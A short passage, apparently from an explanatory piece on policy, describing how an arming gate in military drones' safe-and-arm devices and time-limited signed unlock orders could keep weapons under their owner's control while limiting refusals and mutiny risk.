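Building the gate into the safe-and-arm device gives soldiers a reason not to remove it, because they would also lose the fuze that protects them from accidents. The program also requires practice payloads to use the same safe-and-arm device as live ones, so soldiers would discover a faulty gate on the training range.

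The owner can also make refusals rarer by letting one order cover many attacks. Officials could sign an order that unlocks a brigade's drones for 30 days, and technicians could load it by cable before the drones go to the front. The pilots would then need no satellite signal or approval for each attack, while drones in the depots stayed locked. But if the brigade mutinied, it could use the unlocked drones it had left from that month's supply.
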